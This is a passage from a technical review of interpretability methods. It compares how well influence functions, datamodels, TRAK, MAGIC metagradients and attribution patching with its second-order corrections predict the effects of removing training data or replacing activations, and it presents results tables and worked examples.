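Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline with depth to the Taylor approximation. On Iris, they compared the length of the predicted weight change with the length of the actual change from retraining. The correlation between these lengths fell as they added layers, especially beyond a depth of 5, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose. In one deep network, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and increased the Spearman correlation of the influence estimates from 0.47 to 0.72.

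This is weaker evidence against the linear approximation than it looks, because the gap between the predicted and retrained weights includes the effects of damping and unfinished training as well as the Taylor error. A large Hessian eigenvalue also doesn't imply a large Taylor error. The Newton step is inaccurate when the Hessian changes as the weights move, which the largest eigenvalue at the starting point doesn't measure. If the loss is exactly quadratic, one Newton step with the updated Hessian is exact, however large its eigenvalues are.

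Kinks in the loss can also cause errors. Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which has a kink like the one in ReLU. The second derivative of this loss is zero on either side of the kink, however close an example is to it, and the predicted effects were considerably too large. Computing the influence from a slightly smoothed version of the loss raised the Pearson correlation to 0.95, even though the retrained model still used the original loss.

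Retraining can be an unreliable reference for judging influence estimates. Basu and colleagues removed single images from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, trained a ResNet-50 for two more epochs each time, and found correlations below 0.15 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. But two more epochs on the full dataset lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, which is probably far more than the effect of any single training image. The retrained models also varied widely, which could lower the correlation, whereas an equal shift in loss across all of them would not.

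In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption. They concluded that the procedures used to validate influence functions may themselves cause the observed fragility.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts. They went from one to the other in stages and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each stage:

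- Warm-start gap: retraining from the already trained weights instead of the original random ones.
- Proximity gap: adding a penalty on distance from the trained weights, which is what damping amounts to.
- Non-convergence gap: replacing the training objective with one for which the current weights are already optimal.
- Linearization error: replacing the network with its first-order approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
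- Solver error: computing the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

They trained each network, removed 20 random examples one at a time, and averaged the distance between outputs over the training data.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
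| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Linearization error contributes almost nothing to the sum of the five parts, except in the transformer (a small language model), where it makes up about 3 percent. The error grew sharply when Bae and colleagues removed a large part of the training data, and it fell as they widened the network. They found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts in fully connected networks with up to 15 layers. The theory of depth predicts large errors when all the layers change together by a noticeable amount, and removing one example probably changes them too little to cause such errors.

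In the small network, unfinished training can make a good influence estimate look wrong. Suppose training stops when the output at x = 1 is 0.9 instead of 1, and we then remove the example with target 2. The influence estimate is (0.9 − 2) / 10 = −0.11 if we leave out the network's own second derivatives, as such estimates usually do. Retraining to convergence brings the output to 0.889, a change of only −0.011, so the estimate looks ten times too large. But finishing the training on all ten examples would have raised the output to 1. The two finished networks therefore differ by −0.111, which is close to the estimate. Comparing each retrained network with a control trained for the same extra time on all the data can remove much of the gap caused by unfinished training.

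### The question that the estimates answer

Bae and colleagues argue that influence estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity that the estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With a squared-error loss, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ½ (f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; θₛ))² − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ is the trained weights, whether or not training has finished. The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data where they are, the second pushes up the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to θₛ. For other losses, a Bregman divergence, which measures how far two outputs are apart in terms of the loss, takes the place of the squared difference. In the small network stopped at 0.9, with no damping, the PBRF gives a change of −0.122, compared with the influence estimate of −0.11.

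The next table shows Spearman correlations between influence estimates of the change in test loss and three versions of the actual change, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from the random start | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
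| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the PBRF much better than they match retraining, but not perfectly. For ResNet-20, their Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.81, which leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. The linearization error can still be only 0.001 because removing one example changes the function very little. The five-part table gives absolute distances, so it shows that linearization accounts for little of the disagreement with retraining, but not that the linearization error is small relative to the function change.

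The low correlations with retraining also come from a harder test than the earlier ones. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which hardly affect a given test image, while the earlier studies by Koh and Liang and by Basu and colleagues mostly removed the examples with the largest predicted effects. Basu and colleagues also found that retraining from the trained weights gave similar results to retraining from scratch, whereas Bae and colleagues found that the difference between the two, the warm-start gap, was one of the largest gaps they measured.

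Matching the PBRF is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model would have behaved if it had been trained without a certain document, because that depends on the result of retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing a random half of the training data changes a network much more than removing one example, so the effect stands out better from the noise. This is the idea behind the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data, usually all of the same size, and train a new model on each. An attribution method assigns each example i a score τᵢ, an estimate of how much including that example raises a given test output. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its scores:

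g(S) = Σ τᵢ, over the examples i in S.

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between g(S₁), …, g(S_m) and the outputs of the retrained models, averaged over test examples.

Influence functions suit the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because their predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one. But the LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size.

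A high LDS is also weak evidence that influence functions can predict the effect of removing a particular data source. Koh and colleagues point out that removing random examples should change the weights little, because the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. Removing a group of related examples can change the model much more.

Retraining noise puts a ceiling on the score. Two models trained on the same subset differ if their starting weights or batch orders differ, and no prediction made from the data alone can account for that. Let S be the variance in the output caused by the choice of subset and N the variance caused by training randomness. If each actual output is an average over k retrained models, even a perfect prediction of the data's effect has an expected Pearson correlation of only about

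√( S / (S + N/k) ).

If S and N are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 with one model per subset, 0.91 with five and 0.98 with twenty. The ceiling for the Spearman correlation is usually similar. An LDS of 0.6 could therefore come from a poor method or from a good one tested against noisy retraining.

*RL-IF* (2026) traces the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents to their training data. It uses the LDS because removing one record of an agent's experience often had a negligible effect, while randomness in the environment made retrained agents differ substantially. The tests used 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each. Scores that account for the long-term effects of a record predicted the results substantially better than TracIn, a simpler gradient method.

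*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts the LDS with retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks documents known to support a fact above other documents. BM25, a keyword-search formula that uses no gradients, beats gradient-based methods on some of these benchmarks and loses to them on others. Success at retrieval doesn't establish that a method predicts the effect of removal, because a document can state a fact without being necessary for the model to learn it, especially if other documents repeat it.

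### Averaging over models

Ilyas and colleagues introduced the LDS's linear predictor in 2022 under the name datamodels. Their method trains many models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output on a test example based on which training examples were in its subset. The regression coefficients are the scores. The method uses no derivatives, so it avoids all the assumptions behind influence functions, but it requires a great many training runs.

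TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, again uses derivatives. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, TRAK linearizes a trained model in the weights, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and averages the resulting estimates over a small number of trained models. The projection makes the matrix that has to be inverted much smaller. If each gradient is compressed to 4,096 numbers, for example, the matrix has about 17 million entries, whatever the size of the network.

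Averaging reduces how much the estimate depends on one model's random initialization and batch order. The averaged estimate predicts what training does on average, which suits an LDS computed from independently trained models. According to the review, TRAK's attributions are about as good as those of datamodels and take substantially less computation.

### Differentiating through the training run

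There is a way to find the exact derivative of a trained model with respect to its data without assuming an optimum or inverting a Hessian. Training is a long sequence of steps, and the chain rule applies to all of them. Give each example j a weight wⱼ, equal to 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is missing. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the derivative Dₜ of the network's weights with respect to wⱼ follows

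Dₜ₊₁ = (I − η Hₜ) Dₜ − (η/n) ∇L(zⱼ, θₜ), with D₀ = 0,

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and I is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of the example on the step. The first carries forward the effects of earlier steps. This procedure is called unrolled differentiation, and the derivative of a final output with respect to the data weights is its metagradient.

If training converges to an optimum, D stops changing, and the equation gives D = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂). Removing the example lowers wⱼ by 1, which reverses the sign and gives the influence function.

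When training stops early, the influence function's estimate can differ greatly from the actual change in the weights. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, if the removed example's gradient stays at g, the influence function gives a change of 1,000 · g/n. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, however, removing the example shifts the weights by only 95 · g/n. A damping of 0.01 would reduce the influence estimate to 91 · g/n, and a damping of 0.001 would reduce it to 500 · g/n. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of a short training run if its value happens to be right.

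Computing D separately for every example would be impractical, but one backward pass through the entire training run gives the metagradient of one output with respect to all the data weights. This pass needs the network's weights at every step. For a network of 100 million weights trained for 10,000 steps, storing them in 32-bit precision would take 4 terabytes. *GUILD* (2026), which uses metagradients to choose demonstrations for training robots, describes how the REPLAY algorithm avoids storing them all. REPLAY saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the training steps between them to recreate the missing weights.

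*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, uses the exact metagradient m to make a first-order prediction of a model's output after a set of training examples is removed. The prediction is the output of the model trained on all the data, minus the sum of the removed examples' entries in m. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes these predictions as near-perfect.

MAGIC predicts the behavior of a single model, retrained with the same starting weights and data order as the original. This removes the noise that limits the LDS in other tests, so MAGIC's scores aren't directly comparable with TRAK's. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predicting one specific model is harder in one respect. A method that does this perfectly for any random start can also predict the average by repeating the calculation over many starts, but a method that predicts the average may be wrong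 about every individual model.

| Method | Source of the estimate | What it predicts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Inverse Hessian at the trained weights | Shift of the nearby optimum | One linear system per test output |
| Datamodels | Regression on retrained models | Average over training runs | Many training runs |
| TRAK | Projected gradients of linearized models | Average over training runs | A few training runs |
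| MAGIC | Exact derivative of the training run | One specific training run | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, per test output |

### What accurate metagradients imply

MAGIC's prediction is still a first-order approximation, so if it is nearly perfect, the trained model's output must respond almost linearly to the removals tested. The poor results of earlier methods then can't come mainly from dropping higher-order terms. Much of the failure came from estimating the derivative with a formula whose assumptions don't hold, and some came from noisy retraining. Bae and colleagues also measured small linearization errors, which supports this explanation.

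This is consistent with the large errors of networks linearized at their random starting weights. Those linearizations have to predict all the change that training produces, while a metagradient is computed along the real, nonlinear training run and predicts only how that run would change if the data were slightly different.

The approach works only if the result of training varies smoothly with the data weights, and in some training setups it doesn't. In the formula for D, if η times the curvature is 2.2 in some direction, each step multiplies the earlier effects in that direction by −1.2. A hundred such steps would multiply them by about 80 million. The computed derivative would still be correct, but it would give accurate predictions only for changes far smaller than removing an example. Networks trained near the edge of stability come close to this condition.

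*MathaMAGICal* (2026) applies metagradients to the period in which a model acquires a new capability, and reports that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe. One way to make training smoother is to change Adam's division by √v, where v is the running average of a weight's squared gradient. The slope of √v is infinite at zero, so a small change in a tiny v can change the step a great deal. Replacing √v with √(v + c), where c is a small constant, limits the slope. For v = 10⁻¹², setting c to 10⁻⁸ lowers it from 500,000 to about 5,000.

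To check the scores, *MathaMAGICal* resumes training from a saved optimizer state with the same data order, so that the retrained model differs from the original only in its data. The scores apply only to the stretch of training that the calculation covers. An example's score can change, and even switch sign, if the calculation starts from a different checkpoint.

MAGIC requires too much computation to use on more than a small number of test outputs. The metagradients for 100 outputs take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, which is enough to retrain on several hundred subsets and observe the results directly. MAGIC saves computation when there are few outputs and many possible removals, because one metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* aims to reduce the computation by recovering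 the metagradients of many outputs together.

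## Does attribution patching predict the effect of replacing internal activations?

Attribution patching is usually good at finding the parts of a network with the largest effects, but its estimates of those effects range from very accurate to useless. For the neurons of one language model, the total error was less than 2 percent of the total effect. For one robot-control model, the predicted and actual effects were almost unrelated. Using second derivatives or gradients from several points can reduce the error, but in a timed comparison, a few exact measurements reduced it more and took far less time.

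### Replacing one activation

Activation patching measures how much one component of a network, such as a neuron or an attention head, affects an output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, usually called the clean and corrupted inputs. For a language model, one input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other might be the same sentence with a name swapped. The experimenter reruns the network on one input, replaces the component's activation with its value from the other input, and lets the later layers recompute. The component's effect is the resulting change in some score, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

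Let a be the activation in the run being altered, δ the replacement value minus a, and M the score. Then

actual effect = M(a + δ) − M(a),

predicted effect = ∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching needs one run on each input to record the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients, however many components there are, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt.

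Attribution patching saves the most computation on connections between components, because there are so many of them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Measuring all of them exactly on 100 prompts would take more than three million runs, while attribution patching took 1.6 seconds on one GPU. A single backward pass covers all the connections because a component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so every connection into that input has the same gradient.

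### Saturation

For a sigmoid, the predicted effect can be too large or too small. Suppose the score is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the activation being replaced. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.018 at z = 4.

| Replacement | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| From 4 to 0 | −0.07 | −0.48 |

The prediction is about twice the actual change when it starts from the steep part of the curve, but only about a seventh of the actual change when it starts from the flat part, so an important component can look irrelevant. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on which run is used to compute the gradient. Syed and colleagues used the clean run, and Wulff and Cangelosi used the corrupted one.

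Attention heads saturate in the same way. A head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax. With two tokens, the weight on the first is σ(z), where z is the first score minus the second. If the head attends almost entirely to one token, a small change in z barely changes the weights, but a large one can move the attention to the other token.

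### Accuracy on real networks

Syed and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects in a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, because measuring every connection in GPT-2 Small took too much computation. As shown earlier, their R² of 0.27 and slope of 0.531 reflect a weak correlation rather than a general twofold overestimate, although attribution patching did overestimate the effects of a few outlying connections. Several of these start at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Gradually changing such a connection to its new value gives the model a mixture of two embeddings, which it never receives in normal use. Syed and colleagues think this causes the response to level off.

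Even with this weak agreement, the predictions were useful for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with ACDC, which measures the exact effect of removing each connection. Attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two of three tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the third. Finding a circuit only requires large effects to stand out from small ones. On the task with Mary and John, only six connections outside the known circuit had predicted effects beyond ±0.25. The known circuits are an imperfect reference because people found them by hand.

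In the robot-control models, Wulff and Cangelosi replaced the output of the attention step in selected layers and measured the change in the squared error of the predicted movement. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. In π0.5, attribution patching underestimated the effect in most layers, especially the earliest ones, whose output passes through the most subsequent computation. The worst cases were the reversed directions mentioned earlier, where the predictions for four layers were slightly positive but the actual effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35.

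The curvature of the squared error can't explain why the actual effects in those four layers were far lower than predicted. If the movement were linear in the activation, the first-order prediction would leave out only the squared length of the change in movement. That term is never negative, so the actual effect would be at least as large as the predicted one. The network must therefore have responded nonlinearly, unless the two measurements differed in some other way. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model.

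Accuracy also depends on which part of the network changes. Zhang and Wang measured the median relative error for several kinds of component in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. The last column includes a second-order correction, explained later in this section.

| Activation replaced | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
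| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Replacing it changes everything the network has computed up to that point, so the large error is not surprising. Zhang and Wang made a much smaller change by replacing single features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into thousands of parts, most of them inactive at any one time. In two layers of GPT-2 Small, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.9996.

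### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed a variant called AtP* in 2024 to find important components that attribution patching misses. They identified two causes of such misses and a fix for each.

One cause is saturated attention. A head computes its attention scores by comparing vectors called queries and keys. When the replaced activation is a query or a key, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the sigmoid example, where the input falls from 4 to 0, this gives a change in attention weight of −0.48 instead of −0.07. Any remaining error comes from the later layers.

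The other cause is cancellation. A component can raise the score directly and lower it through a later layer. When the two effects nearly cancel, the gradient is close to zero, and a small error in estimating either effect can be larger than the whole estimate. For example, if M = a − tanh(a), replacing a = 0 with a = 1 changes M by 1 − 0.762 = 0.238, but the gradient at zero is 1 − 1 = 0, so the predicted effect is zero.

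To catch such cases, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer with the tanh leaves a gradient of 1, so AtP* no longer misses the component. The average is useful for ranking components, but it doesn't estimate the sign or size of their effects.

Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP* because they found no official code. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, their version lowered the median error from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, while their own second-order correction lowered it to 1.0 percent. This comparison is weak evidence against AtP* because they replaced the outputs of heads, whereas the attention fix in AtP* applies to queries and keys. They also describe the gradient-blocking step differently, as suppressing components whose activation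 region changes.

### Averaging gradients along the path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the starting point with an average over the path to the replacement value. The average over the whole path gives the exact effect:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt.

In practice, one computes the gradient at a limited number of points. For the sigmoid from 0 to 4, five gradients at the midpoints of five equal intervals give 0.482, which is correct to three decimals. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) locates task-related activations with a version that averages only two gradients, those of the clean and the corrupted run. For the sigmoid this gives (0.25 + 0.018) / 2 · 4 = 0.54, with the right sign in both directions. *SAGE* cites earlier work in which this version did about as well as the longer average when the inputs differed only in a small, specific way.

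Averaging gradients also helps when the starting gradient is zero, as it is for KL divergence. But following each component along its own path takes several forward and backward passes per component, while activation patching gets each component's exact effect from one forward pass. Integrated gradients therefore saves computation only if all the components move together and share the same passes.

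Moving the activations together changes what the method estimates. Suppose the score is v · w, both activations are 1, and both replacement values are 2. Replacing only w raises the score from 1 to 2, and the ordinary gradient predicts this increase exactly. If v and w move together, the gradient for w rises from 1 to 2 along the way, and averaging it gives an estimate of 1.5 for w. The extra 0.5 is half of the interaction between v and w, which isn't part of the effect of replacing w alone.

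### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient at the starting point and add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the replaced activation. The correction doesn't require the full Hessian. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second one differentiates ∇M · δ, which gives the product Hδ.

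When the sigmoid's input changes from 4 to 0, the second-order term is −0.14, so the corrected estimate is −0.21. This is three times the first-order prediction but less than half of the actual −0.48. For large replacements, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps, compute the corrected estimate at the start of each step, and add the results. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the error is at most L‖δ‖³ / (6K²). With five steps, the sigmoid estimate is −0.481.

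They tested the correction on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The models had to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, continue "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year, and complete factual statements. They corrupted the name prompts by swapping a name, and the year and fact prompts by replacing the token at a fixed position with a random one. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of actual effects. Integrated gradients used ten points on a separate path for each head.

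| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Small | Years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Years | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
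| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

A fourteenth result, for the years task in Gemma-2-2B, is left out here because a note in the paper says the model's tokenizer doesn't suit that task.

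One step lowers the error by 4 to 62 percent in every row but one. The paper's text gives a reduction of 72 to 90 percent in this measure, but those figures match the reduction in the median error over all heads. Errors are harder to correct for the heads with the largest effects.

In Pythia-410M on names, applying the second-order correction in one step more than doubles the error. A correction can overshoot, as it does for a sigmoid when the input moves from 2 to 6. The actual effect is 0.12 and the first-order prediction is 0.42. Adding the second-order term, −0.64, gives −0.22, which has the wrong sign. Shorter steps prevent this, and in Pythia-410M five steps bring the error below that of attribution patching.

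The results on facts are harder to explain. With enough steps or points, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect. Instead, their errors stay between 32 and 64 percent and differ by at most half a percentage point. In Pythia-410M on names, the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.3 to 18.5 percent when the number of points increased from 10 to 35. Curvature along the path probably doesn't cause the remaining error. The reference measurement may differ from the quantity that the two methods estimate. If so, the table also overstates the error of attribution patching.

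Zhang and Wang conclude that the multi-step correction matches or beats integrated gradients for the same number of backward passes. The difference was statistically significant in two of nine comparisons, both in favour of the multi-step correction. They also note that on Pythia-410M names, five steps beat integrated gradients with 35 points, which needs 3.5 times as many backward passes. But integrated gradients with 10 points, which needs the same number of backward passes as the five steps, did better than both. In theory, integrated gradients should be more accurate for the same number of backward passes whenever the score is smooth. Once the steps are short, K correction steps leave about 16 times the error of integrated gradients with 2K midpoints.

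The correction improved the estimates for some individual heads but hardly changed the overall ranking. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names. Its actual effect was 0.77, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, the Kendall correlation between the estimated and exact rankings, which compares the order of every pair of heads, was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it.

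### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network after the replaced component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. For neurons, they found that the second derivative of the score was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on f″(z) alone produced errors above 750 percent.

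This shows that f″(z) can't stand in for the network's second derivative, but not that the curvature arises later in the network. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the score is

M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²,

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. Only the second part comes from later nonlinearity. In the small network v · tanh(z), where z = w · x, nothing after the neuron is curved, yet the network's second derivative is v times the local one. With v = 66 the ratio would be 66. If v varied enough from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low as well. A fair local correction would include M′.

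For neurons, by contrast, most of the error probably arises in the activation function itself. In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2 percent when the replacement comes before this function and 4.3 percent when it comes after, even though the later layers are the same in both cases. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures are 35.4 and 6.2 percent. An attention head's output does not pass through an activation function of its own, so all of its curvature comes from later in the network.

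### What the reliability score misses

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|,

which is the size of the correction relative to the first-order prediction. When R is small, attribution patching should be accurate. When it is near 1, the error may be as large as the prediction. They recommend treating components with a score above 0.3 as suspect.

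For the sigmoid from 4 to 0, R is 1.9, which is a clear warning. From 0 to 4, R is zero because the sigmoid's second derivative is zero at z = 0, so the correction changes nothing even though the prediction is about twice the actual change. Dividing the path into two steps gives a corrected prediction of 0.55, because the second step starts at z = 2, where the curve bends. R also misses the error for ReLU units that switch on or off along the path. Comparing the slopes at the two ends, 0.25 and 0.018, would reveal the sigmoid's error in both directions.

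In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the predictions that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had errors that large. When a badly predicted component was paired with a well predicted one, the badly predicted component had the higher score in 70 percent of pairs. In a separate analysis that split components by the size of the replacement, this figure was above 97 percent outside the quarter with the smallest replacements.

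Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every component and then correcting only the flagged ones. In GPT-2 Small on the names task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28 percent of the computation. But the score already contains the correction, so correcting a scored component takes no further calculation. The flag is more useful for choosing which components to measure exactly.

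### What the correction costs

The second-order correction takes little compute only if one Hessian-vector product is used for all the components. Zhang and Wang attribute its speed on large models to computing one product for all the replacements together and taking each component's share from it. Each share then includes interactions between components. In the example with v · w, the second derivative with respect to w alone is zero, so the correction for w should be zero. The joint product instead gives a correction of 0.5, so the estimate becomes 1.5, the same wrong value that integrated gradients gives when v and w move together.

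Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured the size of such interactions in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 1,152 attention heads. For each head, they took the root of the sum of squares of its second-order interactions with the other heads and divided it by the size of the head's own second-order term. The median ratio was 77, compared with 5.8 with only 32 heads. A joint product over many heads can therefore consist mostly of interactions.

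Computing separate products avoids the problem but takes longer than exact measurement. In one test on Qwen3, a Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the exact measurements ran in batches of 16. The next table shows results from Zhang and colleagues for the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, on factual statements. The results are averages over the three layers and 30 groups of prompts, and the error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

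| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| One-step correction for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points, for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 73 |
| Exact measurement of the largest predicted effects | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| 256 exact measurements and a shared shift | 1.23% | 1.30 |
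| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 53 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took three times as long as measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. Integrated gradients matched the five-step correction's error in less than half the time, as the theory predicts.

Attribution patching alone was accurate to within 2 percent here, while the earlier test on facts gave an error of 61 percent for attention heads in the same model. The two studies used different components, scores and error measures, so the contrast doesn't show that neurons are easier to predict than heads. An error figure for attribution patching means little without those details.

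### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

The shared shift in the table relies on two patterns that Zhang and colleagues found in the errors. First, a few components account for most of the total error. In an example with GPT-2, the top four accounted for 80 percent of it. Second, the remaining errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign.

Suppose the estimates for eight neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.80. The absolute errors add up to 0.96. Measuring the last neuron's effect exactly reduces the total to 0.16. The median error of the other seven is 0.02, and adding this to each of their estimates reduces the total to 0.08.

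In practice, one has to estimate the median error from a sample. Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons by predicted effect, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure 64 neurons, eight from each group. They shift the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error and use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest predicted effects.

The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. In the example, the neuron measured first had an error of 0.80, and shifting the other seven estimates by that amount would raise their total error from 0.16 to 5.46. Zhang and colleagues tried a milder version of this mistake. They used the median error of the neurons with the largest predicted effects, which raised the error in eight of nine settings.

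Using a representative sample made the average error in Gemma-2-9B 17 to 26 percent lower than using the same computing time to measure the largest predicted effects exactly. The reduction was 11 to 24 percent in two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. The improvement is moderate partly because the errors only partly agree in sign. In Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in only 43 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the task. The shift also did little to help find the most important neurons, because both methods already identified nearly all of the top ten.

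Errors can also recur across prompts, which makes it possible to correct the estimate of a component's average effect. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 groups of prompts and calculated the average error for each measured head. They then added these averages to the attribution-patching estimates for 100 new groups, without measuring anything on the new prompts. On factual statements, this cut the error of the estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent in two models. Estimating the average effects from the 1,600 measurements alone gave 6 to 15 times the error of the corrected estimates.

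The same correction raised the error by 52 percent in Qwen2.5-7B on names. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its predicted effect was large, and its errors there may not be typical of its errors elsewhere. Where the correction did help, they project that it would have to be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much time as its 1,600 measurements took. For an analysis with fewer prompts, that time is better spent on more exact measurements.

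## Do gradients predict how the output responds to a changed input?

Gradients predict the effect of a small enough input change, but most tests make large changes, such as blanking out part of an image. In those tests, the predicted and actual output changes agreed almost perfectly for a shallow text classifier, but the predictions for a large image classifier often had the wrong sign. Training can make an image classifier's loss much closer to linear around each input. In language models, for about half of the relations tested, a linear map built from gradients gave the same answer as the model for most subjects.

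### Gradient times input

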